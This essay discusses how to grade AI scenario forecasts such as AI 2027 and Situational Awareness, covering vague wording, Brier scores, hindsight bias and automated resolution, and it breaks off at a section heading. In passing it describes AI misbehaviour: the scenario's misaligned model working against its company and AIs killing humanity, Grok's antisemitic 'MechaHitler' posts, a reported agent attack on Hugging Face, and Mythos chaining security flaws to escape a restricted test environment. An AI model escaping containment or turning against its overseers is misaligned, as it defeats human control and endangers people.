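# How to grade vague, conditional and mistimed predictions in AI scenario forecasts

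## What is a scenario forecast, and why is it hard to grade?

A scenario forecast is a prediction written as one detailed, dated story. The authors describe one period, work out what would follow in the next, and continue until they reach an ending. The best-known example in artificial intelligence, *AI 2027* (April 2025), runs from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to machines that outdo humans at every task by the end of 2027.

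Enough of its dates have now passed for people to grade it, and the grades differ. In *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader judged that events ran about one month behind the story. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), two of the scenario's authors put progress on the measurable items at roughly 65% of the pace they had depicted. The two grades cover different items, and one is a delay while the other is a speed, so it isn't obvious whether they conflict.

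Planners also write scenarios, usually several at once, and do not expect anyone to grade them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has ten endings, and in one of its scenarios AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses. The think tank offers the set to help policymakers prepare. Most of the paths must turn out wrong because they contradict one another. *AI 2027*, by contrast, states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy", and adds that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right.

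### Three scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published his first scenario, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and continued this way to 2026. In the story, companies sell chatbots that are fun but erratic, then spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single model. China and the United States fight over chips in 2024. In 2025 AIs match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, and in 2026 AI assistants finally do useful economic work. Kokotajlo fully expected the world to diverge from this story quickly. He said anyone who held that against him should produce a story of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is a fairly demanding grading rule because it compares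 a story with rival stories rather than with a perfect record.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team, followed in June 2024 with the essay series *Situational Awareness*. It runs to 165 pages, according to Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), which also notes that he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do the intellectual work humans do). Aschenbrenner (2024) has more argument and less plot than Kokotajlo. He extends trends in computing power for training and in the efficiency of algorithms, which each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, or about tenfold a year together, and he adds further gains from turning chatbots into agents. He predicts that machines will outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026, that the US government will start some form of AGI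 project by 2027 or 2028, and that superintelligence will arrive by the end of the decade. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", which a grader can hardly mark wrong, since an event can be strikingly plausible in 2024 and still not happen.

*AI 2027* is the most elaborate of the three. It credits Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean with the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander with rewriting it in a livelier style. The leading company in the scenario is OpenBrain, which is fictional so that the team could avoid singling out a real firm. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal the weights of one model (the numbers that make up a trained system), and by autumn 2027 safety researchers have evidence that the newest model is working against the company. A committee then has to decide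 whether to press on. In the "race" ending it does, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending the company moves to a safer design and humans stay in control. Lifland told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), that the team wrote the second ending because they wanted to work out what success would look like and worried that a single ending would make them seem surer than they were.

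AI 2027 combines a story with a panel of numbers that changes as the reader scrolls, and separate supplements forecast computing power, timelines, takeoff (the climb from automated coding to superintelligence), security and the goals that AIs might have. These parts do not fit together perfectly. Lifland told Filan that the team finished most of the compute forecast early and used it in the scenario, but did the timelines and takeoff forecasts later, when moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that the story stayed on 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying. A grader therefore has to decide which part to treat as the prediction. For OpenBrain's revenue, for example, the panel shows $35 billion for the year 2026, while the AI Futures Project, in its own grading, cites $55 billion in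 annualised revenue (the current rate extended over a year).

### How an ordinary forecasting question works

Forecasters normally work with single questions, which are much narrower than a story. Each question has a claim, a deadline, resolution criteria, a probability and a score. Resolution is the decision, after the event, on whether the claim came true, and the resolution criteria are the written conditions for making that decision.

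*2025 in AI predictions*, one reader's grading of many forecasters, includes a nearly complete prediction. Aidan McLau gave a probability of 0.6 that in 2025 one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a handful of famous open problems in mathematics. The prediction has a claim, a deadline and a probability, but it doesn't specify whether a proof counts once a model has produced it or only once mathematicians have checked it. The omission didn't affect the grade, because the grader found the claim false.

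The usual score for such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. McLau's forecast scores

(0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.

Lower scores are better. If a model had solved the problem, he would have scored (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. Because the error is squared, forecasters expect a worse score if they overstate or understate their confidence. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

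Sceptics' predictions take the same form and can have the same gaps. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the claims made for language models, predicted that no single system would solve more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025. The prediction has a threshold and a deadline but no probability, so a grader can't calculate a Brier score for it.

Some forecasting questions require a number instead of a yes or no. In a survey that the AI Futures Project describes, respondents predicted that the best score at the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether models can repair faults in real software, would be 88%. The actual figure was 81%. Because the forecast was a number, its meaning is clear, even if people disagree about how bad a seven-point miss is.

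A forecast of when something will happen can be summarized by its mode, the most likely date, or its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in each of 2028, 2029 and 2030, and 25% later or never. The mode is 2027. The cumulative probability is 30% by the end of 2027, 45% by the end of 2028 and 60% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in 2029. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 70% chance that the event won't happen that year. Kokotajlo and Lifland use both terms in this sense in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They need both because the year in the title of *AI 2027* was a mode, and their medians were later.

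### What a story leaves out

*AI 2027* offers an example to compare with this standard. Under "Late 2026", it says that the "job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil" because AIs can now do everything a computer science degree teaches. In the scenario, OpenBrain has just released Agent-1-mini, a model ten times cheaper than its predecessor. The right-hand column below shows one way to turn the line about jobs into an ordinary forecasting question, using invented figures.

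| Part of the question | In the passage | A possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | "turmoil", a vague word | Unemployment among recent computer science graduates exceeds 10% |
| Deadline | "Late 2026", a loose date | In any month from October to December 2026 |
| Condition | Unstated, though the cheap model comes first in the story | If a leading company has released a model at a tenth of the earlier price |
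| Probability | Missing | 60% |

Operationalisation means replacing a loose claim with something observable, and every row of that column involves a choice that the authors did not make. Another grader could just as reasonably count job advertisements or starting salaries and reach the opposite verdict. The condition is easy to overlook because a story presents events one after another, without an "if". If no company releases such a cheap model, one grader might mark the claim about jobs false and another might declare it void, meaning that it gets no score.

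A user of the prediction market Manifold tried this conversion on the same passage. In *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, the user turned several of its lines into questions with a closing date of 31 December, and promised to avoid any that were impossible to resolve accurately. Traders at one time gave 48% to the line about the computer science degree and 62% to a change in the mainstream view of AI. The market supplies a deadline and a probability, but the probability comes from the traders rather than the scenario's writers. The phrase "everything taught by a CS degree" was also left unchanged, so somebody still has to decide what "everything" covers. The market's revenue question uses a figure of $45 billion, which matches neither figure given above.

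Vague words cause trouble even where the authors think the case is easy. They had predicted that companies would update their models "frequently" instead of finishing them once, and in their own grading they judged that this was happening. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post gave the prediction a B− to B. The commenter had taken "frequently" to mean something like retraining every day or week, and pointed out that the authors had never specified what it meant.

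### Why write stories at all?

Lifland told Filan that writing a detailed scenario involves a trade-off. Vague statements, or statements that take no stance, are more likely to be true, but detail gives readers specific hypotheses to examine, which he thinks is valuable even when any particular hypothesis is unlikely. His team tried to make the scenario as plausible as its level of detail allowed. They tried to depict what they thought most likely on the large matters, such as timing, misalignment (AIs with goals that their makers did not intend) and government involvement, and filled in smaller details that they did not expect to come true. For example, Lifland recalled giving the AIs' exact goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

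If a story contains twenty details, and each has a 90% chance given that all the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Kokotajlo says in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is far less likely to be true than a few targeted claims, and that its author is certain to get many things wrong. He regards stories as a complement to ordinary forecasting. Writing one can reveal that a possibility is more coherent than expected, or that its plot holes cannot be fixed. Lifland also runs a survey of ordinary forecasting questions. The 2026 edition, which the AI Futures Project published in January, covers topics including benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion.

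Lifland raised a further difficulty that seems to me underrated by most graders, or at least rarely appears in their scorecards.

 

Lifland pointed out another problem with building a story only from the likeliest steps. Suppose a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any month. An author who always writes down the likeliest outcome will leave it out every time. Yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so the finished story would be too calm. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more wild events, although critics can easily attack each one. A grader who marks every such event as a separate failed prediction penalises the authors for making the story as a whole more realistic.

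### Who does the grading

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the 2025 portion of *AI 2027* themselves. They know better than anyone what they meant, which helps with loose wording but also leaves room for generous readings, and they have reputations to protect. But they also have a practical reason to grade honestly, because they adjust their forecasts based on how fast events are moving relative to the scenario. Their estimate of this relative pace later rose from 65% to roughly 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Some of their grades were severe. For example, they rated uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up software or research work, as well behind schedule, largely because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. A reply on the AI Futures Project blog (2026) concedes that this was arguably too harsh.

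Outsiders have to work with numbers they did not construct. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders had to explain that a 17% uplift figure described a pace of progress, not a level. Readers who publish scorecards may also have a personal stake in the answer, if they changed their plans because of a scenario or dismissed it in public. One safeguard is to state in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, as a reader does for Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026).

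Concessions from rival forecasters carry some weight because rivals gain when someone else's forecast fails. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was only partly a rival to *AI 2027*. It supplied forecasts to the project, but it also studied the project's models before publication and concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive. A year later, one of the company's forecasters wrote that the scenario had felt farfetched, but that many of the scenario's specific predictions now seemed "scarily close".

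Running trackers also grade forecasts, and some are partly automated. The *AI 2027 tracker* follows 53 predictions. Its maker says the project is also meant to create a sense of urgency about safety, which might favour alarming verdicts. Some people use chatbots to grade. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog, for example, posted an estimate from ChatGPT 5.4 Pro that put the pace at 70%. A chatbot has no track record to defend, but whoever writes the prompt still chooses the question and the evidence.

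All of these graders must first decide what a loose phrase meant, how much credit a half-right claim earns, and how to score a prediction if the event comes a year early or its condition never holds. They must also decide whether to grade the story or the probabilities published with it, and how many misses would count against the whole forecast.

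## How should loose wording be read once the events are known?

To reach a verdict on a sentence in a scenario, a grader splits it into separate claims, decides what each claim means, chooses something observable that would show whether it came true, and then checks for it. People who grade *AI 2027* mostly agree about what happened in 2025 and 2026. They disagree about the grades because they choose different meanings and observables, usually after they have read the news.

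### From a sentence to a verdict

One sentence in the scenario's section on mid-2025 makes at least four claims about coding AIs: they become more autonomous, they take instructions through office chat programs (Slack or Teams), they make large changes to code without help, and they sometimes save people hours or days of work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland, in their grading for the AI Futures Project, conceded that people did not use agents especially heavily through Slack or Teams. They still called the passage fairly accurate because people were using agents more and more autonomously, which made "the spirit of the prediction" correct. The claim about saved time could hardly have failed, since one programmer who saved an afternoon would satisfy "sometimes". Even a randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, doesn't contradict the claim, though it found that open-source developers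 took longer over their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025.

Their evidence for the passage was that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $500 million in run-rate revenue by September 2025, with usage up more than tenfold in three months. This shows that many people were paying for a coding agent, but it is much weaker evidence of how long the agent could work without a human, which was the claim they wanted to support.

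A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found a similar gap in another verdict. In the scenario, a model called Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help in designing bioweapons. The project judged this to be on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had both raised their official risk levels for biology. The reader pointed out that Anthropic had only said it "could not rule out" needing the stricter level, and that OpenAI had said it expected upcoming models to reach the higher one. Companies can raise a risk level as a precaution, so the level is a rather poor measure of what the models can do.

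Knowing the outcome makes these choices harder. In the 1970s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff began experiments on what became known as hindsight bias. People who know how an episode ended tend to overestimate how predictable the ending was, and they struggle to set that knowledge aside. A grader can therefore start to feel that a sentence always had the meaning that fits the events.

Knowing the outcome can also make a correct prediction look easier than it was. Commenting on *Checking in on AI-2027*, Cole Wyeth wrote that, as far as Wyeth remembered, the scenario's predictions for 2025 had not seemed particularly radical when they came out. Memory is weak evidence, but forecasts recorded at the time can test it. The scenario put the SWE-bench Verified score at 85% by mid-2025, while survey respondents expected 88% by the end of the year. These forecasts are close, so Wyeth's memory seems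 about right, at least on that item.

A grader who remembers everything correctly can also go wrong by having too many observables to choose from. Suppose a loose claim has five reasonable observables, each with a 30% chance of favouring the forecaster. If the five are independent, the chance that at least one favours the forecaster is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The chance that at least one goes against the forecaster, which is all a hostile grader needs, is 1 − 0.3⁵, or more than 99%. Real measures of the same claim are correlated, so both figures are too high, but a grader who looks at all five results before choosing one can still reach almost any verdict.

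### Letter, spirit and the careful reader

The simplest rule is to apply the words as written. It works best on the scenario's footnotes, which contain numbers: 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified.

Even a number needs some interpretation. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the best SWE-bench Verified score of mid-2025 at 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1, while *Checking in on AI-2027* credits the same model with 80% in August. The difference probably comes from whether a grader accepts scores obtained by running many attempts in parallel and selecting among them. One commenter thought such scores shouldn't count, partly because they may cost more than paying a person to do the work. They also noted that the highest score on the public leaderboard was 65.4% when the scenario appeared, and inferred that its authors had not been thinking of parallel attempts. But the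 authors' own grading starts from 72%, so they can't have been working from the leaderboard.

Other parts of the text can settle what a word meant. When the reader took "frequently" updated models to mean daily or weekly retraining, the authors replied that the scenario has continual learning arriving in early 2027. This is a good answer because the January 2027 section presents a model whose weights change every day as something new, which would make little sense if this had already happened in 2025. Anyone could have made this argument from the text in April 2025, without asking the authors what they meant.

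Grading by the spirit is riskier because the grader has to summarise the sentence and then grade the summary. The authors summarised the point of the Slack passage as autonomy. But the same paragraph says that the AIs of 2025 "function more like employees", and in a footnote in a July 2025 copy of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain trains its model to use Slack so that it fits into company workflows. If the point was that AIs would work as part of the staff, the light use of Slack is at least a partial miss.

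A grader can test a reading by imagining the opposite result. Suppose companies had sent agents thousands of instructions through Slack, but the agents had needed constant supervision. If the authors would then have claimed success based on the literal wording, they are using whichever rule favours them. Nobody can know what they would have claimed, so a grader should choose one rule for the whole document before starting to grade.

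The reader who graded Aschenbrenner's essays after two years tried to avoid both problems. The grader read ambiguous claims as a careful reader would have in 2024, and refused "the most defensible retreat available in hindsight". The scorecard's only "Wrong" verdict depends on this rule. It went to the prediction that open-source models would fade and secret algorithms would give the United States a lasting advantage. By mid-2026, according to the grader, the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the best proprietary systems and cost far less.

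On a narrower reading, Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay proprietary, which was still true. The grader rejected this reading because the essays recommend treating model weights as state secrets, which would achieve little if rivals could download something nearly as good a few months later. A commenter objected that the prediction was a miss but not a clear one, because the open models were still far behind and investors were evidently betting that the leading companies had a durable advantage. The grader replied that having a lead is different from being able to deny others the technology, but admitted that the margin was not huge.

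The grader would have avoided most of this dispute by splitting the claim into three parts. "Open models fade" was false, and "the best models stay proprietary" was true. The two of them were mainly arguing about the third part, whether the lead is large enough to keep the technology from a rival country, which was still unsettled.

The careful reader is hypothetical, and the grader who imagines that reader already knows the outcome. The grader's case is still fairly strong because it rests on the essays' own policy argument, which anyone can check. Reviews from the time would be better evidence, since they record what actual readers thought the text meant.

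### A footnote about provoked chatbots

For late 2025, the scenario predicted that there would be "no longer any incidents so extreme as in 2023–2024" from ordinary use of AI. Its examples from those years were Google's Gemini telling a user to die and the behaviour of Sydney, an erratic early persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic messages on X.

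According to a footnote that complicates the grade, the earlier incidents were interesting because users did not appear to have asked for or encouraged such behaviour, and people who try will still be able to get AIs to say all sorts of things. In their grading, Kokotajlo and Lifland called MechaHitler a potential counterexample but said it was unclear how much it should count, because it combined user prompting with autonomous behaviour.

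The July 2025 copy of *AI 2027* already contained the exception, seven months before the authors graded the scenario, so they did not invent it to protect their grade. A written exception is part of the prediction, and a grader who ignored it would be grading a different claim.

The prediction was that there would be no such incidents, so a single one makes it false. In a mixed episode, a grader can therefore check the individual posts for an extreme one that no user had asked for or encouraged. If there is one, the prediction failed, however many other posts users had provoked. The authors' own description, which includes autonomous behaviour, suggests that it did fail.

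The grader also has to read the footnote as strictly for the older incidents as for Grok, because applying a looser standard to them would be rewriting it. Sydney's strangest messages came in conversations with people too, so if any contribution from a user is enough to exclude Grok, the same standard might exclude Sydney and leave the prediction with nothing to refer to.

### A benchmark that its makers replaced

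The footnote on computer use predicted a score of 65% on OSWorld. For comparison, it gave scores of 38% for Operator, an OpenAI agent, and 70% for a typical skilled person. By the time readers checked the prediction, a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified had replaced the original test. *Checking in on AI-2027* at first overlooked the change and compared the prediction with the new test. After a commenter pointed out the difference, it added a correction and argued that the tests were close enough to treat as one.

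There is a reasonable case for this, since the new version mainly fixed bugs and skilled people score around 70% on both. But individual models' scores changed a lot. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rose from 28% to about 36%, while Operator fell from 38% to 31%. The commenter who raised the problem had at first seen only the rise, and estimated that the best score on the original test was about 55.6%, which would have been a large miss. After learning that some scores had fallen, the commenter withdrew the claim that progress was obviously slower.

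Judging roughly from these two models, a score on the new test might correspond to anything from 8 points lower to 7 points higher on the old one.

| Result on OSWorld-Verified | Score | Rough equivalent on the original | Is 65% reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, late September 2025 | 62% | 54–69% | Unclear |
| A system built on GPT-5, early October 2025 | 70% | 62–77% | Probably |
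| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 75% | 67–82% | Yes |

Two models provide little basis for a conversion, and other models' scores may have changed by more. Still, the table shows that Sonnet 4.5's three-point shortfall means very little, and that the prediction had almost certainly come true by March 2026. The 75% figure comes from a chatbot's estimate that someone posted on the AI Futures Project's blog, which attributes it to OpenAI's own tests.

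A substitution like this is fair if the reason for it has nothing to do with the grade. Here the benchmark's makers changed the test because it had faults, and they would have done so whatever the scenario had predicted. The grader should then also use the new test for the later OSWorld prediction of 80% in early 2026, and should convert the starting point along with the target. Operator began at 31% on the new test, so measuring the improvement from its old score of 38% mixes two scales. If the two tests give different verdicts, the grader should include both verdicts in the scorecard.

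### A graph with a mistake in it

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. *AI 2027* had a graph on its website of how the horizon at 80% reliability would grow on the way to a superhuman coder in March 2027. In December 2025 its authors added a note saying that they had made a mistake when generating the curve, along with a trajectory that actually came from their timelines model.

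The two curves give quite different grades to the same AI systems. At the end of 2025, the pace multiplier (the speed of real progress divided by the speed depicted) was 0.66 against the graph as first published, or about a third slower than predicted. It was 1.04, or slightly faster than predicted, against a central trajectory from the April 2025 model. The AI Futures Project reported both figures and added that its newer model, had it existed in April 2025, would have given a figure between them.

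Both figures are useful. Anyone who saw the graph in April 2025 and planned around it relied on a forecast that turned out too fast, and 0.66 measures how that forecast did. For deciding whether to trust the model's account of AI progress, 1.04 is the better figure, because the model never produced the faulty curve.

The correction counts as interpretation if an outsider can run the unchanged April 2025 model and get the new curve, but as a new forecast if the authors changed a parameter. The word "central" also leaves some room for choice, because the authors chose one of the trajectories that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. Choosing a central one is natural, but they did so after most of the year's data had come in. A grader could remove the doubt by giving the range of multipliers for all the trajectories that reach the milestone in that month.

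The mistake also affects how people read the story. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog concluded from the graph that Agent-1 needed a time horizon of between one working week and one month. No real model had come close, so the reader asked how the authors could count their statements about Agent-1 as mostly correct. The same reader noticed that the authors now gave two figures for the end of 2026 and described both as AI 2027's speed. The figure was about three working weeks in the original model and about a year, more than fifteen times as long, in a trajectory the authors had made by hand in the newer one. Anyone who plans to grade that item in January 2027 should decide now which figure counts.

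### A survey that the authors came to doubt

When Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario again in August 2026, their largest error was on how much attention the public pays to AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no progress. They wrote that AI nevertheless seemed to be getting much more public attention than a year earlier, and wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure.

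They may well be right about the measure. The scenario has 20% of Americans naming AI as the country's most important problem in October 2027, and it is hard for any issue to reach a high share on that type of question. People can talk about AI every day and still name inflation. Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* asks forecasters for a similar figure for January 2028. Their estimate was 11.7%, but one reason listed for expecting less was that all technology issues together had stayed below 0.5% despite the events of the previous three years. Immigration stood at only 14%, even though people could name several problems. The share naming AI might not rise until long after other signs of attention had.

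However, the authors could have known all of this when they chose the measure. A reader objected that the prediction had failed in spirit as well as in letter. The reader thought most of the public had either not heard of that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face or had dismissed it as hype. The reader also thought the authors' impression was biased because they mostly meet people who react to AI news. One of the authors agreed that outsiders who know nothing else should trust the chosen metric over the authors' impressions, but added that other measures, such as the number of members of Congress who talk about catastrophic risks from AI, might show a rise.

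Other measures might be better, and if so the authors could use them for future predictions. The old prediction should still be graded by the survey, perhaps with a note on the survey's weaknesses. Replacing the survey now would mean looking for a new measure after seeing an unfavorable result. The case for replacing it would be stronger if the authors had also checked whether the measures on which they did well, such as revenue, were too easy.

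The author also suggested leaving salience out of the tracking altogether, since public awareness doesn't make AI capabilities advance faster or slower. That seems right for someone who uses the grades to forecast when powerful AI will arrive. It would be wrong for someone asking whether the story is coming true, because the public's reaction is part of the story. The author acknowledged that dropping the item would have made progress look faster. A grader who scores timelines and the story separately doesn't have to drop the item.

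### Matching by analogy

These cases all start with a sentence in the scenario. A grader can also start with a striking event and look for a sentence that resembles it. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) does this with several events, and some of the matches are much better than others.

| In the scenario | In reality | How close? |
|---|---|---|
| The Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain, in late 2026 | Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, in July 2025 | Same kind of buyer and deal, more than a year early |
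| Training in coding and web browsing also makes Agent-1 a good hacker | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds thousands of serious software flaws, which the company attributes to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy | Same ability, much the same cause |
| OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 internal, and only a small circle knows what it can do | Anthropic announces Mythos publicly and gives access to about 40 organisations | No general release, but little secrecy |
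| OpenBrain sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" as possible whistleblowers, in May 2027 | The US government designates Anthropic a "supply chain risk", in February 2026 | Different actor, target and motive |

The match in the last row is the hardest to accept. In the scenario, individuals lose their positions at a lab because others fear they will leak. In reality, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, acted against a whole company that had refused certain terms, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. A federal judge then blocked the designation. FutureSearch argues that the political logic was the same, with safety commitments treated as disloyalty.

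This doesn't show that a prediction came true, though it may be a perceptive remark about politics. To make the two events match, a grader has to reduce both to something like "people who care about AI safety suffer for it because others doubt their loyalty". Many events would fit that description, such as a researcher losing a grant, a senator attacking a nonprofit, or a company disbanding a safety team. If at least one such event was likely in any given year, finding one is weak evidence that the prediction came true.

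Anthropic's role also changes, from representing OpenBrain in the first three comparisons to representing OpenBrain's victims in the fourth. In the scenario, the leading company and the government get along at this stage, and FutureSearch notes that OpenAI, which accepted the terms Anthropic had refused, fits the story better. A grader who treated Anthropic as OpenBrain throughout would have to count the blacklisting as evidence against the scenario.

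The forecaster who wrote the comparison concedes that a story is hard to evaluate, because there is no way to measure how many details were right or how close they came. Even so, the comparison helped move the forecaster's expected date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031. Before using an analogy as a grade, someone should write down the general claim that the two events share, list the other events that would have satisfied it, and look for events from the same period that contradict it. The comparison about sympathizers does badly on this test, but the hacking comparison does well because the scenario named a cause as well as an effect.

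### Sceptics' loose claims

Sceptics' predictions can be just as vague. Suppose someone predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" in a given year. When researchers told Mythos to try to break out of a restricted environment, it combined four security flaws, reached the internet and emailed a researcher. The forecaster at FutureSearch thought this was scary, but a sceptic could reply that the researchers had asked it to try and that nobody was hurt.

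The sceptic's claim has the same form as the one about extreme chatbot incidents. It rules out a whole class of events, so one clear member of the class makes it false. As with the scenario's predictions, an exception for tests counts only if it was in the text before the email appeared. Without such an exception, the grader could look at what the sceptic was arguing against. Someone answering a prediction of mass casualties probably meant something much worse than an email. If that is unclear too, the grader should void the claim, and the sceptic shouldn't later list it as a correct prediction.

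In the discussion under *Checking in on AI-2027*, Wyeth recalled having written something like "I expect this to start not happening right away" about the scenario, then clarifying in the same conversation that this did not refer to 2025. That clarification is part of the prediction because Wyeth made it before the results were in, even though "right away", written in the spring of 2025, literally includes 2025. If Wyeth had first offered it in October, it would have been a retreat from the prediction.

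Another sceptic, on the AI Futures Project's blog, made a claim that is much easier to grade, expecting reality to fall behind the scenario "by a higher percentage every year". The authors' estimates of the relative pace rose between February and August 2026, which so far goes against the claim, although they had also removed some old predictions from the calculation. A fair test would compare the same predictions at the end of each year.

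### Taking choices away from the grader

The most direct remedy for loose wording is to write the questions before the events. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses a survey that the group AI Digest built around something like the worldview of AI 2027. About half of its questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest were about real-world effects, including cyberattacks, loss of human control, revenue and public perception. Because the questions named the benchmarks, nobody had to choose them afterwards. But such a survey tests a worldview rather than a text, so scenario writers can do well on it even if their story turns out wrong, or the reverse.

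For a scenario that already exists, several people can grade it separately. They should first agree on the list of claims, and then each write down a reading and an observable for every claim before seeing anyone else's. It also helps to publish how often they agreed, with a correction for luck. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

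Suppose two graders each mark 40 of 50 claims true and agree on 38 of the 50, or 76%. If each had said "true" at random 80% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of claims. Kappa is therefore (0.76 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.25, which is poor. The claims they disagree on are probably the loosely worded ones, and a careful grader would report them separately.

Agreement among graders doesn't protect against hindsight bias, since they have all read the same news. Someone who hasn't followed AI, or a language model whose training data end before the events, could write the resolution criteria, but either would have less information than the graders about which data sources exist.

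When a forecast expresses likelihood vaguely, it can be scored by having readers infer the probability that the text conveys, a method Paul Lehner and colleagues described in 2012. Readers may infer very different probabilities. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" meant very different odds by it. Suppose four people who don't know the outcome read Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible" as 40%, 60%, 70% and 90%. The median is 65%, so if AGI doesn't arrive by 2027, the Brier score is 0.65² = 0.42. Individual readings would give scores from 0.16 to 0.81, and a range that wide is a reason to declare the claim void.

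This works less well on a scenario, because its events are written as plain facts. Readers would infer probabilities near 100% even for details that the authors thought unlikely.

A panel can also judge a whole scenario at once. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts to predict what share of the panel would later choose each of several scenarios as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario. A critic in the comments on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) objected that the institute had presented such figures as ordinary probabilities when nobody had asked the experts for a probability, and the institute changed the wording of its report. Another weakness of the method is that the closest scenario can still be a poor description of what happened.

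AI agents can do some of this work. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at FutureSearch that writes forecasting questions and later resolves them. An agent with web access proposes rough questions from any text, usually a news article. Another adds resolution criteria, and others check each question for quality, ambiguity and whether a machine could resolve it. Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro then look up the answer, and the system uses a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, if they disagree.

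The system wrote 1,499 questions in the autumn of 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. An expert checked a random 100 by hand and found four errors. Two were plainly wrong answers, and two were answers to questions the system should have declared void. Allowing for the small sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. They also estimate that about 3.9% of the questions were impossible to resolve properly, compared with roughly 8% on Metaculus, where people write the questions. But other experts who read 149 of the questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

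An error rate of 4.9% would put two or three wrong verdicts into a tracker with 53 predictions, which is probably no worse than a tired human would do. But the system reached that rate by keeping only about one in nine of the 14,073 questions it drafted, after removing weak ones and duplicates. Someone grading a scenario can't discard most of the text because it is hard to resolve. The system's checks also test whether a question is clear, while the grader needs to know as well whether it is faithful to the sentence it came from. For example, "Will any Slack-based coding agent pass one million users by December?" is clear but may have little to do with what Kokotajlo meant.

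The agents also tend to make the same mistakes. Two copies of Gemini with the same instructions disagreed on 70 questions, while a copy with different instructions disagreed with each of them on 100 or more. On their own, the three Gemini agents would not have declared any question void. They tended to accept search results without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Someone who grades a scenario with several chatbots should therefore vary the models and the instructions, and tell the chatbots that "void" is an acceptable answer.

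The hardest questions for the system required it to establish that something had not happened. A lack of reports is good evidence of this if the event would have made headlines, but weak evidence if it might have gone unnoticed. Kokotajlo and Lifland reasoned this way in August 2026 when they judged that China had not yet carried out the merger of AI projects described in the scenario. They said they probably would have heard about it, but added that they aren't experts on China.

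## How much credit should a partly correct prediction get?

Even after a grader settles what a sentence means, only part of it may have come true. In the scenario's sentence about the coding AIs of mid-2025, three of the four claims were correct, while the one about Slack or Teams was mostly wrong. The sentence is false if only complete successes count, and gets half credit if there is a middle category. If the grader scores each claim separately, it gets three-quarters, or two-thirds if the grader drops the claim about saved time as too easy.

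One sentence doesn't matter much, but over a long list the same choice can move the total by tens of percentage points.

### Hits, partials and misses

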